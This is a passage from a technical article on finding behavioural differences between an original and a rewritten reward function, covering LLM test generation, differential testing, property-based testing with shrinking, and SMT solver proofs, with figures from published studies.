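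| Model | Null | Empty | Zero | Exactly at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33 → 69 | 49 → 55 | 56 → 81 | 50 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 31 → 66 | 39 → 54 | 51 → 78 | 50 → 88 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22 → 34 | 29 → 41 | 48 → 64 | 46 → 88 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that models do well on values that appear in the code and badly on values they have to think of themselves. The results for thresholds only partly fit this conclusion. The threshold appears in a comparison such as x < 5, yet with the plain prompt the models tried the exact value half the time or less. Planning and feedback nearly closed that gap but helped much less with empty inputs.

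These figures may understate what the tests cover, because the researchers' analysis couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments. The researchers also expected a null test for every parameter that could hold a null, even if no caller would pass one. Meyer would call some of those tests unnecessary.

Tests can reach full branch coverage, meaning they exercise every outcome of every condition, and still miss a boundary value. Shi and colleagues give the example of a guard that checks whether a string is null or empty. One test with an empty string and one with a non-empty string cover both outcomes, but neither tries null. Likewise, `[]` and `[True]` cover both outcomes of the guard `if not results` in the old reward function without testing None.

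A test also needs the right expected output, and Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) found a problem with this in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*. They took programs for which a model had written a fully passing set of tests, made small changes to the programs, and asked the model in a fresh session to write new tests for the changed versions. The study covered eight models and 22,374 changed programs.

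Some changes altered the program's meaning, for example by making a loop stop one step early, a typical boundary mistake. After such changes, only 66% of the new tests passed. Over 99% of the 23,977 failing tests would have passed on the original program, which the model hadn't seen in that session. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns remembered from training. The prompt contained no specification, so the models may instead have guessed what the program was for and taken the shortened loop to be a bug.

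Other changes kept the meaning the same, such as replacing x < 10 with "not x ≥ 10", which is equivalent unless x is NaN. The pass rate still fell from 100% to 79%. Part of this drop may come from how the researchers chose programs. They kept only those whose first set of tests all passed, and a second attempt at the same program might not have done as well.

A model's expected outputs may match neither the old version of a rewritten condition nor the new one. The programs in this experiment came from a public collection of solutions to programming problems, so a model could have seen the originals in training. It is less likely to have seen a private reward function, and would have to guess what reward an empty list should get. But the inputs in its tests are still useful, and the tester can run the old function on them to get the expected outputs.

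## What does running both versions on the same inputs show?

The old function can supply the expected output for any input, so a program can generate thousands of inputs, run both versions on each, and report every disagreement. This is called *differential testing*. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on compilers, which translate source code into machine code. At the computer maker DIGITAL, McKeeman generated random C programs and gave each one to several compilers. If one compiler crashed, ran forever, or produced a program whose output differed from the others, he had a possible bug. Ray's experiment with pairs of buggy and strict verifiers was also a differential test.

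Running both versions catches a difference on empty, null, zero or boundary inputs only if the tester includes an input that triggers it and the comparison counts the two results as different.

### Where the inputs come from

Recorded inputs are the easiest to get. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) surveyed 117 engineers at Google, where hundreds of teams compare a changed program with its previous version, often on production data. About 43% used the whole dataset. Most of the rest took a simple sample, such as random records or the first 1%.

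For the training log with one empty list in 100,000 attempts, replaying the whole log through both reward functions finds the difference, but a random 1% of the log has only a 1% chance of including that attempt. Some Google teams use tools that choose records to cover every value in each field. These tools would keep the empty list if the list's length were one of the fields. No sampling method will help if the log has no empty list.

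GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes a tool that runs the old and new code on live requests in random order, records any mismatch, and returns the old result, so users never see the new one. A training run could do the same by training on the old reward and logging the new one. But the old reward discourages empty lists, so the model may produce too few of them before the switch to reveal a mismatch. It would be safer to also keep running the old function after the switch and watch for mismatches, which takes almost no compute for functions this small.

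Random inputs can cover cases nobody has recorded, but they need some structure. McKeeman found that random characters rarely got past the first stage of a compiler, so he moved on to programs with correct syntax, and then to programs with correct types. For the reward function, random lists of True and False work better than random Python objects, because most random objects make both versions fail.

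Making inputs more sensible can also remove the edge cases that need testing. Many of McKeeman's generated programs stopped because they divided by zero, so he considered those tests wasted and made division less frequent. That's reasonable for C, which doesn't define the result of dividing by zero, but tests of the reward function need to include a length of zero. His tests still caught a compiler that gave a wrong answer for `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, which guards against zero much as the old reward function did.

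McKeeman also warned that testers forget some inputs, such as command-line options and configuration files. The threshold t is probably such an input. A test that generates random lists but leaves t at a default of 0.5 can't find the rounding difference at 0.55, however long it runs.

A *coverage-guided* fuzzer records which parts of the code each input runs, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and alters them to make more. Dristi and Dwyer's DIFUZZI collects coverage from both versions and reports it at the end. Only the old reward function has a guard, so if the report shows that the guard's `return 0.0` never ran, no empty list was among the inputs. Coverage doesn't show whether the inputs tested the rounding difference, since any passing list and any failing list together cover both results of the comparison.

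DIFUZZI has a language model write a generator that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into suitable inputs, using the old program and at least one example input as a guide. DIFUZZI then checks that the generator compiles, runs without errors on 100 random byte strings, and produces inputs that the old program accepts. A generator can pass all three checks without ever producing an empty list.

### The chance of missing a rare input

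Suppose a share p of a generator's inputs expose the difference, and the tester draws N inputs independently. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so the chance that every draw misses is

> (1 − p)ᴺ

| Share p | Miss with 5 draws | Miss with 1,000 | Miss with 2,000 | Draws for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 0.004% | almost 0% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 37% | 14% | about 3,000 |
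| 0.00001 | 99.995% | 99% | 98% | about 300,000 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | impossible |

If each random input has a small probability p of exposing a difference between the two versions, a tester needs about 3/p inputs for a 95% chance of finding one. If 1,000 random inputs reveal no difference, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.3%.

The UK AI Security Institute's implementation of *KernelBench*, a benchmark on which language models write fast code for graphics processors, runs each program on only five random inputs by default. Five random inputs have a 95% chance of exposing a fault only if the fault affects at least 45% of inputs.

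The probability p of drawing a particular input depends on the generator, so the tester can change it. If the length of the list is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, then p for the empty list is 0.001, and 1,000 draws miss it 37% of the time. With lengths from 0 to 9, p is 0.1, and 29 draws have a 95% chance of including the empty list.

But the short lists cannot reveal the rounding difference at t = 0.55, which appears only in lists of at least 100 results. Suppose lengths run from 0 to 100 and each test passes half the time. A list with exactly 55 passes in 100 turns up in about 0.048% of draws, so a tester who draws 1,000 lists misses it 62% of the time and needs about 6,200 draws for a 95% chance of finding it. If every list has 100 results, as in a training set with 100 tests per task, 61 draws give the same chance. So it makes sense to use two generators, one for short lists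 and one that copies the lengths and threshold of the training run.

For coverage-guided fuzzers, the formula is only a guide, because they build new inputs from old ones, so the inputs aren't independent. By default, DIFUZZI stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. Dristi and Dwyer ran DIFUZZI on pairs of programs that existing tests had shown to differ. It found a difference in every pair where one program was a copy of the other with a single planted edit, but in only 92% of the pairs where the second program was a separately written solution.

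### When do two outcomes count as equal?

Even if a test runs the right input, a careless comparison can hide the difference. The following code records what happened when a function ran:

```python
def outcome(f, results, t):
    try:
        return ("value", f(deepcopy(results), t))
    except Exception as e:
        return ("error", type(e))
```

When the input is None, the old reward function returns 0.0 and the new one raises a TypeError. Programmers sometimes write the comparison so that it records any exception as 0.0, which makes the two versions appear to agree. Skipping every input on which either version fails also hides the difference.

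Skipping some failures can be reasonable. *ChangeGuard* (Gröninger, Souza and Pradel, 2024) runs a changed Python function outside its project and fills in missing values with guesses from a language model. A bad guess can cause an exception that would never occur in normal use, so the tool compares exceptions only if they come from a `raise` statement or a failed assertion. It draws no conclusion from a run with any other exception. It would therefore ignore the difference on None, because the TypeError comes from Python's built-in `sum`.

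Many comparisons also allow a small tolerance for decimal numbers, since harmless rewrites often change the last few digits. McKeeman printed only a few significant digits for this reason. To see what a tolerance can hide, consider another rewrite of the reward function, which avoids division by zero by adding a tiny number to the length:

```python
def padded(results, t):
    return 1.0 if sum(results) / (len(results) + 1e-9) >= t else 0.0
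```

For any positive t, the rewritten version returns 0.0 on the empty list, as the old version does. On ten passes in ten, it computes a share of 0.9999999999 instead of 1. If a tester compares the shares with a tolerance of one in a million, the two versions agree on every non-empty list. But with t = 1, every perfect score now earns 0.0, including ten passes in ten. At lower thresholds, lists whose share exactly equals the threshold lose their reward. Comparing the final rewards would have exposed this. A tolerance is safe only for numbers that the code doesn't later compare with a threshold.

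A fixed tolerance also fails when the correct outputs are tiny. If they are all smaller than the tolerance, a program that always returns zero will pass. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* repaired tasks that multiplied inputs by numbers that shrank the outputs to almost zero.

Comparing the outputs within a tolerance can miss a NaN. Suppose the reward is the share of passes, and someone rewrites the function with NumPy's `mean`. On an empty list, the old version returns 0.0 and the new one returns NaN. The check `abs(a - b) > 1e-6` is then false, so a test that relies on it reports no difference. Writing the check as `not abs(a - b) <= 1e-6` catches this case, but it also reports a difference when both versions return NaN. The simplest solution is to handle NaN before applying any tolerance, counting two NaNs as equal and a NaN as different from any number.

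If a function returns a list whose order doesn't matter, the tester can sort both lists before comparing them. Turning them into sets is riskier because it also hides missing duplicates. If the comparison pairs items with Python's `zip`, it stops at the end of the shorter list. If the new version wrongly returns an empty list, the check that all pairs match therefore passes because there are no pairs to compare.

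The `deepcopy` in the code above gives each version its own copy of the input. Without it, an old version that removed results from the list as it counted them would leave the new version an empty list. To catch a rewrite that changes its argument, the tester also has to compare the two copies afterwards, as ChangeGuard does.

Some differences appear only after the method returns. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java method that returned a new list of tokens until someone shortened it to return a fixed-size view of the object's internal array. The two lists are equal when the method returns, so comparing them shows no difference. But a caller who tries to add a token now gets an exception, and one who replaces a token also changes the internal array.

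The comparison itself is worth testing. One Google engineer told Gulzar and colleagues that comparing a program with itself had indicated a significant regression, presumably because its output varied from run to run. Comparing the old version with itself reveals such noise. A tester can also remove the guard from a copy of the old function and check that the test reports the ZeroDivisionError on the empty list.

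### What the method finds in real projects

Gröninger and colleagues begin with a change to Scrapy, a Python library for collecting web pages. The old code used a request's own retry limit if it had one and a default otherwise. A developer simplified this to `request.meta.get('max_retry_times') or self.max_retry_times`. If a request sets its limit to 0, the new code treats the 0 as missing and uses the default. The developers noticed the mistake and fixed it several days later.

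ChangeGuard detects this difference, and the values it tests make such cases easy to hit. It picks integers from −100, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10, 100 and any that appear in the code. Its strings include the empty string, and its lists have zero to four elements. If the five lengths are equally likely, a fifth of its lists are empty, so its limit of 300 runs is more than enough to try one.

The researchers tested the tool on 224 changes from ten open-source projects, after deciding by hand which ones changed behaviour. It flagged 91 of the 131 that changed behaviour and 27 of the 93 that didn't. Most of the false alarms involved calls to outside functions whose effects the tool couldn't detect. It missed real changes mainly when the difference appeared only with specific values, or combinations of values, that the model didn't produce.

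The projects' own regression tests caught only 10 of the 131 changes. That comparison is a little unfair because 92 of the changes had no conclusive test result, for example because the project didn't build. The tests caught 10 of the 39 changes with a conclusive result, which is still a far lower rate than ChangeGuard's overall rate.

SemaDiff uses a language model, GPT-5 in the main experiment, to read a change and write a small class that calls the changed code. The model then writes tests meant to give different results if the behaviour has changed. On 183 changes from seven Java projects, the tool flagged 53 of the 95 that altered behaviour and raised no false alarms on the other 88. Some of the 42 misses may be impossible to catch this way, because Ayub and colleagues counted added functionality as a change in behaviour, even if the change only made a private method public. A test that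 calls that method directly wouldn't compile on the old version.

When the same model read each change and gave a verdict, it was right in 86% of cases, compared with 76% for SemaDiff. But more than 15% of the changes it flagged were harmless. A model that reads the code can notice a difference that no test input reached, so its opinion is useful for choosing inputs to try. But running the code provides an input for each reported difference, which anyone can check.

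Newer models can flag many more rewrites as changing behaviour. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 217 *refactorings*, which are rewrites meant to improve code without changing what it does. The model flagged 197, and the study's experts confirmed 64 of those. Some of the other warnings may still be right, because the experts judged only the edited code and some of the model's warnings concerned the rest of the project.

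### How often do AI rewrites change behaviour?

Dristi and Dwyer used differential testing on programs rewritten by six language models and found differences in 933 of 3,538 rewrites. Each model rewrote 364 programs from three benchmarks, once for speed and once for simplicity, which gave 4,368 rewrites in all. Dristi and Dwyer removed the 830 that didn't compile or timed out. They ran the rest and the originals on the same generated inputs, 2,000 for a single function and 1,000 for a whole program.

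| Model | Rewrites that changed behaviour |
|---|---|
| Codestral | 35.1% |
| StarChat2 | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 22.0% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |

About 26% of rewrites changed the program's behaviour, whether the goal was to simplify it or speed it up. The rate was 32% for whole programs and 22% to 25% for single functions.

The benchmarks' own tests missed about 22% of the bad rewrites, and having more tests didn't seem to help. The tests missed 22.4% in a benchmark with about 21 tests per problem and 21.6% in one with 3. Dristi and Dwyer suggest the extra tests may mostly exercise the same paths through the code.

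The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading these figures as rates for everything the models wrote, because the study had already removed some of the failures. The overall failure rate would be 21% if all 830 removed rewrites were equivalent to the originals, and 40% if none were.

The study is probably weaker evidence about degenerate inputs than about ordinary ones. The generated inputs had to satisfy constraints that GPT-4 inferred for each program and people then checked, a procedure from *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025). This avoids counting differences on nonsensical inputs. But if a constraint requires a list to have at least one element, the test never includes an empty list, and p is 0. We can't tell how often this happened.

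An earlier experiment with ChangeGuard gives similar rates. Gröninger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to improve functions from the same ten projects while preserving their behaviour. The tool flagged 87 of 187 rewrites by GPT-3.5 and 143 of 258 by GPT-4. The researchers inspected 30 flagged rewrites from each model and confirmed that 21 of GPT-3.5's and 16 of GPT-4's changed behaviour. If those samples are typical, about 33% of all GPT-3.5's rewrites and 30% of GPT-4's changed behaviour, not counting any changes that the tool missed.

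One of GPT-4's mistakes involved an empty list. The function it rewrote decides whether to allow a name, given a list of patterns to include and a list to exclude. If the include list is empty and the name matches nothing on the exclude list, the original returns True. GPT-4 shortened the ending to `return not exclude`, which returns False whenever the exclude list isn't empty. Anyone who used only an exclude list would have found every name blocked.

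All of these models are now old, and comparable rates for models released in 2026 are hard to find. *RefactorAssist* (2026) reports that 80.8% of the best model's rewrites passed their unit tests, but that model was again GPT-4o, and unit tests miss some differences that fuzzing finds. *REFINE* (2026) includes the newer Gemini 3.1 but checks the rewritten code without running it. Between 81.8% and 90.0% of rewrites passed its overall check, depending on the model. The weakest result was for important calls that assert a condition or signal a failure. Only 57.1% of each model's rewrites preserved them. Losing such a call doesn't prove that behaviour changed, but these calls often deal with unexpected inputs, so the inputs that would have triggered them are worth testing.

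## How do property-based tests reach empty and zero inputs?

A *property-based test* checks a general statement about code, called a *property*, on many automatically generated inputs. For a rewrite, the property is that old(x) equals new(x) for every x in the domain. This is differential testing again, but the tester uses a library's *generators* to produce random inputs of a given type. The library also simplifies any counterexample it finds, which is called *shrinking*.

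De Vries (2023), in *falsify*, gives a common argument for the method: programmers who overlooked an edge case when writing the code will probably overlook it again when choosing tests. QuickCheck, a library for Haskell, made the method popular, and Hypothesis is a widely used library for Python. With Hypothesis, a test for the running example looks like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

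@given(st.lists(st.booleans()), st.floats(0, 1))
def test_same(results, t):
    assert outcome(old, results, t) == outcome(new, results, t)
```

The function `outcome`, from the section on running both versions, records either a returned value or an exception's type. The `@given` line describes the inputs, as Hypothesis' *Quickstart* explains. Here they are lists of True and False, and thresholds from 0 to 1. To include None, a tester can write `st.none() | st.lists(st.booleans())` for the first argument.

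Shrinking starts only after some input has failed, so it cannot be relied on to find empty or zero inputs, even though reports from property-based testing tools often show them. If two versions differ only on `[]` and the generator never produces `[]`, every test passes and shrinking never starts.

### How soon do the tools try an empty list?

QuickCheck gives every test a *size*, a number that limits how large the generated values can be. Its source code sets a default of 100 tests, with sizes increasing by one from 0 to 99. The standard list generator picks a length between 0 and the size, so the first test always uses `[]`. The first integer is 0 for the same reason. Later tests can also draw an empty list, with probability 1/2 at size 1, 1/3 at size 2, and so on, so a full run produces about five empty lists on average.

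Hypothesis also runs 100 examples by default, down from 200 according to a changelog that PyUp reposted. The number of runs mostly doesn't depend on the data, so a test of one True or False value and a test of long lists get similar limits. Hypothesis' *Glossary* shows two sample runs on integers, and both begin with 0. If the running example's test also begins with the simplest values, it fails on its first input, `[]` with t = 0.0.

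So either library should find the empty-list difference on its first attempt.

Hypothesis stores each input as a *choice sequence*, the list of random choices its generator made. For example, it stores the list [2, 42] as `[True, 2, True, 42, False]`. Each True means another element follows, and False ends the list, so the empty list is stored as `[False]`.

*Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) gives a simplified version of the list generator that uses one random bit to decide whether to add another element. If both outcomes were equally likely, half of all lists would be empty and only about one in 34 million would reach 25 elements, far too few to find the rounding difference. The real generator has extra code to control the expected length.

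### Shrinking by type

QuickCheck shrinks a value with a function that takes the value and returns a list of simpler candidates. The library has such functions for common types, and users can write their own. After a failure, QuickCheck does the following:

1. It gets the list of candidates for the failing input.
2. It runs the test on them in order until one fails.
3. It takes that candidate as the new failing input and goes back to step 1.
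4. When no candidate fails, it reports the current input.

QuickCheck never goes back to a candidate it skipped, so its result is a *local minimum*, meaning that no single shrinking step produces a simpler failing input, though one may exist elsewhere. A shrinker that lists its smallest candidates first is more likely to reach the simplest failing input overall.

The shrinker works from the failing value's type and ignores the constraints in the generator. Suppose a tester has already accepted the difference on empty lists and now generates only lists of 100 results, with t = 0.55. A list with 55 passes fails the test because of rounding. Because the value is a list of booleans, the shrinker may try `[]`. The two versions differ there as well, so QuickCheck accepts `[]` and reports an input that the generator could never have produced, with no mention of rounding.

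Hypothesis' *Integrated vs type based shrinking* gives a similar example. A test generates even numbers by doubling random integers, then checks that each result is even and at most 4. The simplest even number that fails is 6. But a shrinker that uses only the input's type, integer, could try 1, which fails the evenness check, so the test would report the wrong failure. The tester can prevent this by repeating the generator's restrictions inside the test, but this gets harder as the data gets more complicated.

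### Shrinking the random choices

Hypothesis avoids this problem by changing the choice sequence and running the generator again, which MacIver and Donaldson call *internal reduction*. Every simplified input is therefore one that the generator could have produced at random. If the generator makes only lists of 100 results, Hypothesis will report a list of 100 results.

The reducer prefers some sequences to others according to *shortlex order*:

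> a comes before b if a is shorter, or if they have equal length and a has the smaller value at the first place where they differ.

Shorter sequences usually produce smaller inputs. Among sequences of equal length, the second rule moves numbers towards 0 and booleans towards False.

Suppose the test above has reached a list of 25 results with 7 passes, and t = 0.28. In Python, 0.28 × 25 evaluates to 7.000000000000001, so the new function withholds the reward. The choice sequence has 52 entries: two for each result, one for the False that ends the list, and one for the threshold.

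| Change tried | Choices | Old | New | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting input) | 52 | 1.0 | 0.0 | fails |
| Delete a failed result | 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | passes, so undo |
| Delete a passed result | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | passes, so undo |
| Turn one True result into False | 52 | 0.0 | 0.0 | passes, so undo |
| Replace the whole list with `[False]` | 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | fails, so keep |
| Replace 0.28 with 0.0 | 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | fails, so keep |

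The final sequence is `[False, 0.0]`, and the report shows `results=[], t=0.0`. A reducer that could remove only one result at a time would have stayed at 25 results, because no list of 24 fails with this threshold.

To replace the whole list, a reducer must know which choices belong to it. Otherwise, it would have to try every stretch of the sequence with every possible replacement length, which takes on the order of n³ attempts for n choices. Hypothesis reduces this to the order of n by recording where each generator starts and stops reading. The version that MacIver and Donaldson describe has 15 kinds of change, including deleting stretches of the sequence and replacing stretches with zeros.

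Some generator designs make shrinking easier. If a generator drew the length first and then the elements, the reducer would have to lower the length and remove a later entry at the same time to delete an element. With the "another element follows" design, the reducer can delete two neighbouring entries.

A third approach, *integrated shrinking*, used by another Haskell library, Hedgehog, attaches to each generated value a tree of simpler versions. De Vries explains that it has a weakness when one random value depends on another, as when a generator picks a list's length and then its elements. For example, [1, 1, 0] is a counterexample to the property that all elements of a list are equal. Dropping the last element gives [1, 1], which passes, so the reducer has to simplify the first element, giving [0, 1, 0], before it can drop the last one and reach [0, 1]. In integrated shrinking, once the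 reducer starts on the elements, it can't return to the length without losing its progress, whereas internal reduction can move freely between the two.

### How well do shrinkers work?

MacIver and Donaldson compared Hypothesis with Picire, a general-purpose reducer that works on text, and C-Reduce, built mainly for C programs. They started from 200 C programs that exposed compiler bugs and 200 Python programs that exposed bugs in a code formatter. The table shows averages.

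| | Before | Hypothesis | Picire | C-Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C programs: size in bytes | 1,964 | 812 | 345 | 120 |
| C programs: test runs | – | 762 | 3,139 | 3,968 |
| Python programs: size in bytes | 417 | 72 | 76 | 71 |
| Python programs: test runs | – | 1,285 | 529 | 863 |

The three tools did about equally well on the Python programs. On the C programs, Hypothesis could only produce programs that the program generator could produce, and that generator adds at least 410 bytes of standard code to every program. The other tools could delete this code, but they needed a separate check that the shortened program was still valid C.

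On five small benchmarks from earlier research, Hypothesis and QuickCheck mostly reached counterexamples of similar size, but Hypothesis used roughly two to four times as many test runs. The exception was a benchmark designed to be hard for QuickCheck, where Hypothesis reached an average size of 2.1 with 95 runs and QuickCheck reached 11.3 with 1,439. In tests of SymPy, an algebra library, Hypothesis produced failing inputs 17% smaller than those from a version of *delta debugging*, a classic method that removes parts of an input and checks whether the failure remains. But Hypothesis needed about 20 times as many runs.

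MacIver created Hypothesis, so he had a stake in the result, but the paper claims only that internal reduction works well enough to be useful. The main advantage of internal reduction is that testers don't have to write shrinkers.

In *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (2026), Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos compared QuickCheck with Hedgehog and Falsify, a Haskell library by de Vries that shrinks random choices much as Hypothesis does. They planted bugs in four programs. Where they could, they searched exhaustively for the smallest input that exposed each bug and measured how far each shrinker's final input was from it.

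QuickCheck was usually fastest and often came closest to the smallest input, but Falsify did better on one of the four programs. With generators designed to make only valid inputs, 26% to 56% of Hedgehog's shrinking attempts still failed the test, compared with 5% to 12% of QuickCheck's and about 2% to 3% of Falsify's. A high rate means fewer wasted attempts, but it didn't make Hedgehog faster overall. The generators came from earlier QuickCheck versions, which may have given QuickCheck an advantage. The results may not apply to Hypothesis, which the study didn't include.

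These differences hardly matter for the reward function, which runs in microseconds, so even a thousand extra runs add almost no time. It matters more whether the shrunken report still shows the difference the tester needs to see.

### One failure can hide another

In the trace above, the test first failed because of rounding, but the final report was about the empty list. MacIver (2019) calls this *slippage*, where a reducer moves from one bug to another because its check for "still fails" is too broad. To reduce this, Hypothesis treats two failures as the same only if they have the same exception type and come from the same line.

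That doesn't help in the running example, because every difference makes the same `assert` fail. On None, the new function raises a TypeError, which Hypothesis could have distinguished from a failed assertion, but the helper `outcome` catches it and turns it into an ordinary value.

If the domain includes None, a failure on None hides the failure on the empty list too. Hypothesis' *What you can generate and how* advises putting the simpler option first, as in `st.none() | st.lists(...)`. Generating None then takes a shorter sequence of choices than generating `[]`, so Hypothesis reports None. The tester sees `[]` only after dealing with None, and sees the rounding difference, if the generator can reach it at all, only after dealing with `[]`.

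One remedy is to put the comparison for each kind of input on its own line:

```python
if results is None:
    assert outcome(old, results, t) == outcome(new, results, t)
elif len(results) == 0:
    assert outcome(old, results, t) == outcome(new, results, t)
else:
    assert outcome(old, results, t) == outcome(new, results, t)
```

The repetition looks pointless, but it gives Hypothesis three locations to tell apart, so shrinking a rounding failure can no longer end at `[]`.

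Listing known inputs by hand can also hide failures. A tester can add `@example([], 0.5)` above the test, and Hypothesis will always run that input before any random ones, without counting it towards the limit of 100. But Hypothesis doesn't shrink listed inputs, and if one fails, the random tests never run. If several fail with the same error, versions since December 2025 show only the simplest and the number of others that failed. If `[]` and 55 passes in 100 both failed this way, the tester would see the empty list, but the rounding case would only be included in the count.

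### Filters that remove the inputs to test

A tester who accepts a difference on the empty list will want to exclude that input so that the search can continue. In Hypothesis, `st.lists(st.booleans(), min_size=1)` never generates an empty list. Calling `assume(len(results) > 0)` inside the test also excludes the empty list, but only after Hypothesis has generated it.

Hypothesis' *Details and advanced features* gives the example of a test that negating a number twice returns the original. Hypothesis reports a failure on NaN, because NaN isn't equal to itself. The test passes once the tester excludes NaN.

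Excluding an input is risky when the tester hasn't yet compared the two versions on it. Cardano's *Test.Tasty.QuickCheck* documents that QuickCheck's `NonEmptyList` type guarantees a non-empty list. Someone who copies this type from a test of an average or a maximum, which needed at least one element, will never test `[]`. A filter can also exclude more than its author meant. The line `assume(t)`, written to skip a missing threshold, also discards t = 0, because Python treats both as false.

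Sometimes a generator produces empty values that the tester thought impossible. In Hypothesis' *Generating the right data*, the tester asks for strings of at least one character and then strips the spaces from both ends. A string made only of spaces becomes empty, and code that reads its first character crashes. The guide adds a filter to remove the empty strings, which makes sense if the program can't receive them. If the program strips its own input, though, users may trigger the same crash.

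The libraries detect filters that discard almost every input. If no input satisfies the assumptions, Hypothesis raises an "Unsatisfiable" error instead of reporting a pass. QuickCheck gives up by default after 1,000 discarded inputs. But neither check detects a filter that removes only the empty list, because plenty of inputs remain.

Filtering also affects which valid inputs a test tries. QuickCheck raises the size by one for every ten recent discards, which moves the search towards larger inputs. But Keles and colleagues found that large random trees rarely passed their filters, so the first counterexamples tended to be small already. Shrinking then brought them only 3 to 9 edits closer to the smallest input, compared with 18 to 98 when generators made only valid inputs.

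### A generator for exact thresholds

Once `[]` is handled, the test in the first example will almost certainly pass, even though the rounding difference remains. The generator draws the list and the threshold t separately. For a list with 55 passes in 100, the two versions disagree only when t is the exact number Python stores for 0.55. If t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of drawing that number is about 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small for any practical number of examples to make finding it likely.

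The tester can instead calculate t from the list, as k/n, where k is the number of passes and n is the length:

```python
@st.composite
def on_threshold(draw):
    results = draw(st.lists(st.booleans(), min_size=100, max_size=100))
    return results, sum(results) / len(results)

@given(on_threshold())
def test_threshold(case):
    results, t = case
    assert outcome(old, results, t) == outcome(new, results, t)
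```

Now every list lies exactly on its threshold. The old function always returns 1.0, and the new one should too, but for lists of 100 results it doesn't when 7, 14, 28, 55 or 56 of them are passes. If each result is a fair coin flip, 8.7% of lists have 55 or 56 passes, so a run of 100 independent lists would miss both counts about once in 10,000 runs. Drawing k separately from 0 to 100 would also test lists above and below the threshold, but only about 0.09% of draws would expose the difference.

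The fixed length of 100 matches a training run in which every task has 100 tests, but the failure report will then contain a list of 100 results, which is tedious to read. Lowering `min_size` to 1 lets shrinking try shorter lists. The shortest failing list in which t equals the pass rate has 25 results, with 7 passes and t = 0.28.

Shrinking may never reach the simplest failing list. If the test fails at 55 passes in 100, deleting any single result makes the failure disappear, because t changes with the list and the rounding error changes with t. Other lists also fail, but they follow no pattern that would help shrinking find them. *Reducing Weird Tests* (MacIver, 2020) describes a test with the same problem, where arithmetic scatters the failing inputs almost at random. Different runs ended at (5, 6, 5), (0, 4, 0) and (−114, −114, −26354). Of these, (0, 4, 0) is probably the simplest, but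 MacIver concludes that no improvement to the reducer would let it find that answer reliably. Someone testing the reward function should therefore not infer much from the list length or number of passes in such a report.

Using exactly k/n still leaves out thresholds that come from other calculations. Someone who wants at least a third of the tests to pass might write the threshold as `1 - 2/3`. Python computes this as 0.33333333333333337, which is slightly larger than the value it gives for 1/3. On a list of three results with one pass, the old function compares 0.3333333333333333 with this threshold and returns 0.0. The new function multiplies the threshold by 3, Python rounds the product down to exactly 1.0, and the function returns a reward of 1.0, which is a false positive.

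The generator can also look for such cases by trying the next float above `k / n`, which is `math.nextafter(k / n, math.inf)`. With that threshold, six of the eight possible lists of three results expose a difference, so a test that uses ordinary short lists will find one quickly. The simplest counterexample is `[False, False, True]` with t = 0.33333333333333337, which a person can check by hand.

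## How does a solver prove that two conditions agree?

An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") can prove that two conditions agree on every input, while testing can only show that they agree on the inputs someone tried. The solver can do this because it works with formulas instead of running the code on one input at a time. Given a formula with unknowns, it looks for values that make the formula true. The "theories" are its built-in rules for numbers, arrays and other data.

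To compare two versions of a condition, a programmer takes four steps:

1. Translate both versions into formulas. This translation is the *encoding*.
2. Add the requirement that the input is in the domain.
3. Add the requirement that the two results differ.
4. Ask the solver for values that meet all the requirements at once.

Any values the solver finds are a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such values exist, so the two versions agree on every input that the encoding covers.

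### The query for the running example

Let s be the number of passes, n the length of the list and t the threshold, and treat all three as real numbers. The query looks like this in Z3, a widely used SMT solver with a Python interface:

```python
from z3 import *

s, n, t = Reals('s n t')
old = And(n != 0, s / n >= t)
new = s >= t * n

solver = Solver()
solver.add(0 <= s, s <= n)   # the domain
solver.add(old != new)       # the results differ
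print(solver.check())
```

The query is satisfiable, and every solution has n = 0 and s = 0, so the solver finds the empty-list case without anyone having to specify it.

If the programmer accepts this difference and adds `solver.add(n > 0)`, the query becomes unsatisfiable. The reason is that multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number preserves it:

> for n > 0, s/n ≥ t if and only if s ≥ t·n

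This result covers lists of every length and every threshold. It also covers impossible cases, such as 2.5 passes in 7.3 tests, but this is harmless because the possible cases are still included. If the solver had returned an impossible case as a counterexample, the programmer would have had to add the constraint that s and n are whole numbers and run the solver again. The proof doesn't cover the other two differences in the running example, because real arithmetic doesn't round and a real number can't be None.

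The solver has two parts. One handles "and", "or" and "not", and selects which comparisons should be true. The other uses the rules of arithmetic to check whether each selection is possible. The conditions s/n ≥ t and s ≥ t·n differ only if the first is true and the second is false, or the reverse. When n > 0, both combinations are impossible, so the conditions agree.

Solvers often do badly when asked whether two results are equal for all inputs, so it can be better to ask for an input that makes them differ. The University of Washington lecture notes *From SAT to SMT* compare y·y with |y|·|y|. When asked whether the two were equal for all y, Z3 took about four seconds for 16-bit numbers and reached no answer for 32-bit numbers. When asked for a 32-bit y that made them differ, Z3 proved in about 0.04 seconds that none exists.

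### Which conditions are easy for a solver?

The difficulty depends on what kinds of data and operations the condition contains.

| Part of the condition | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
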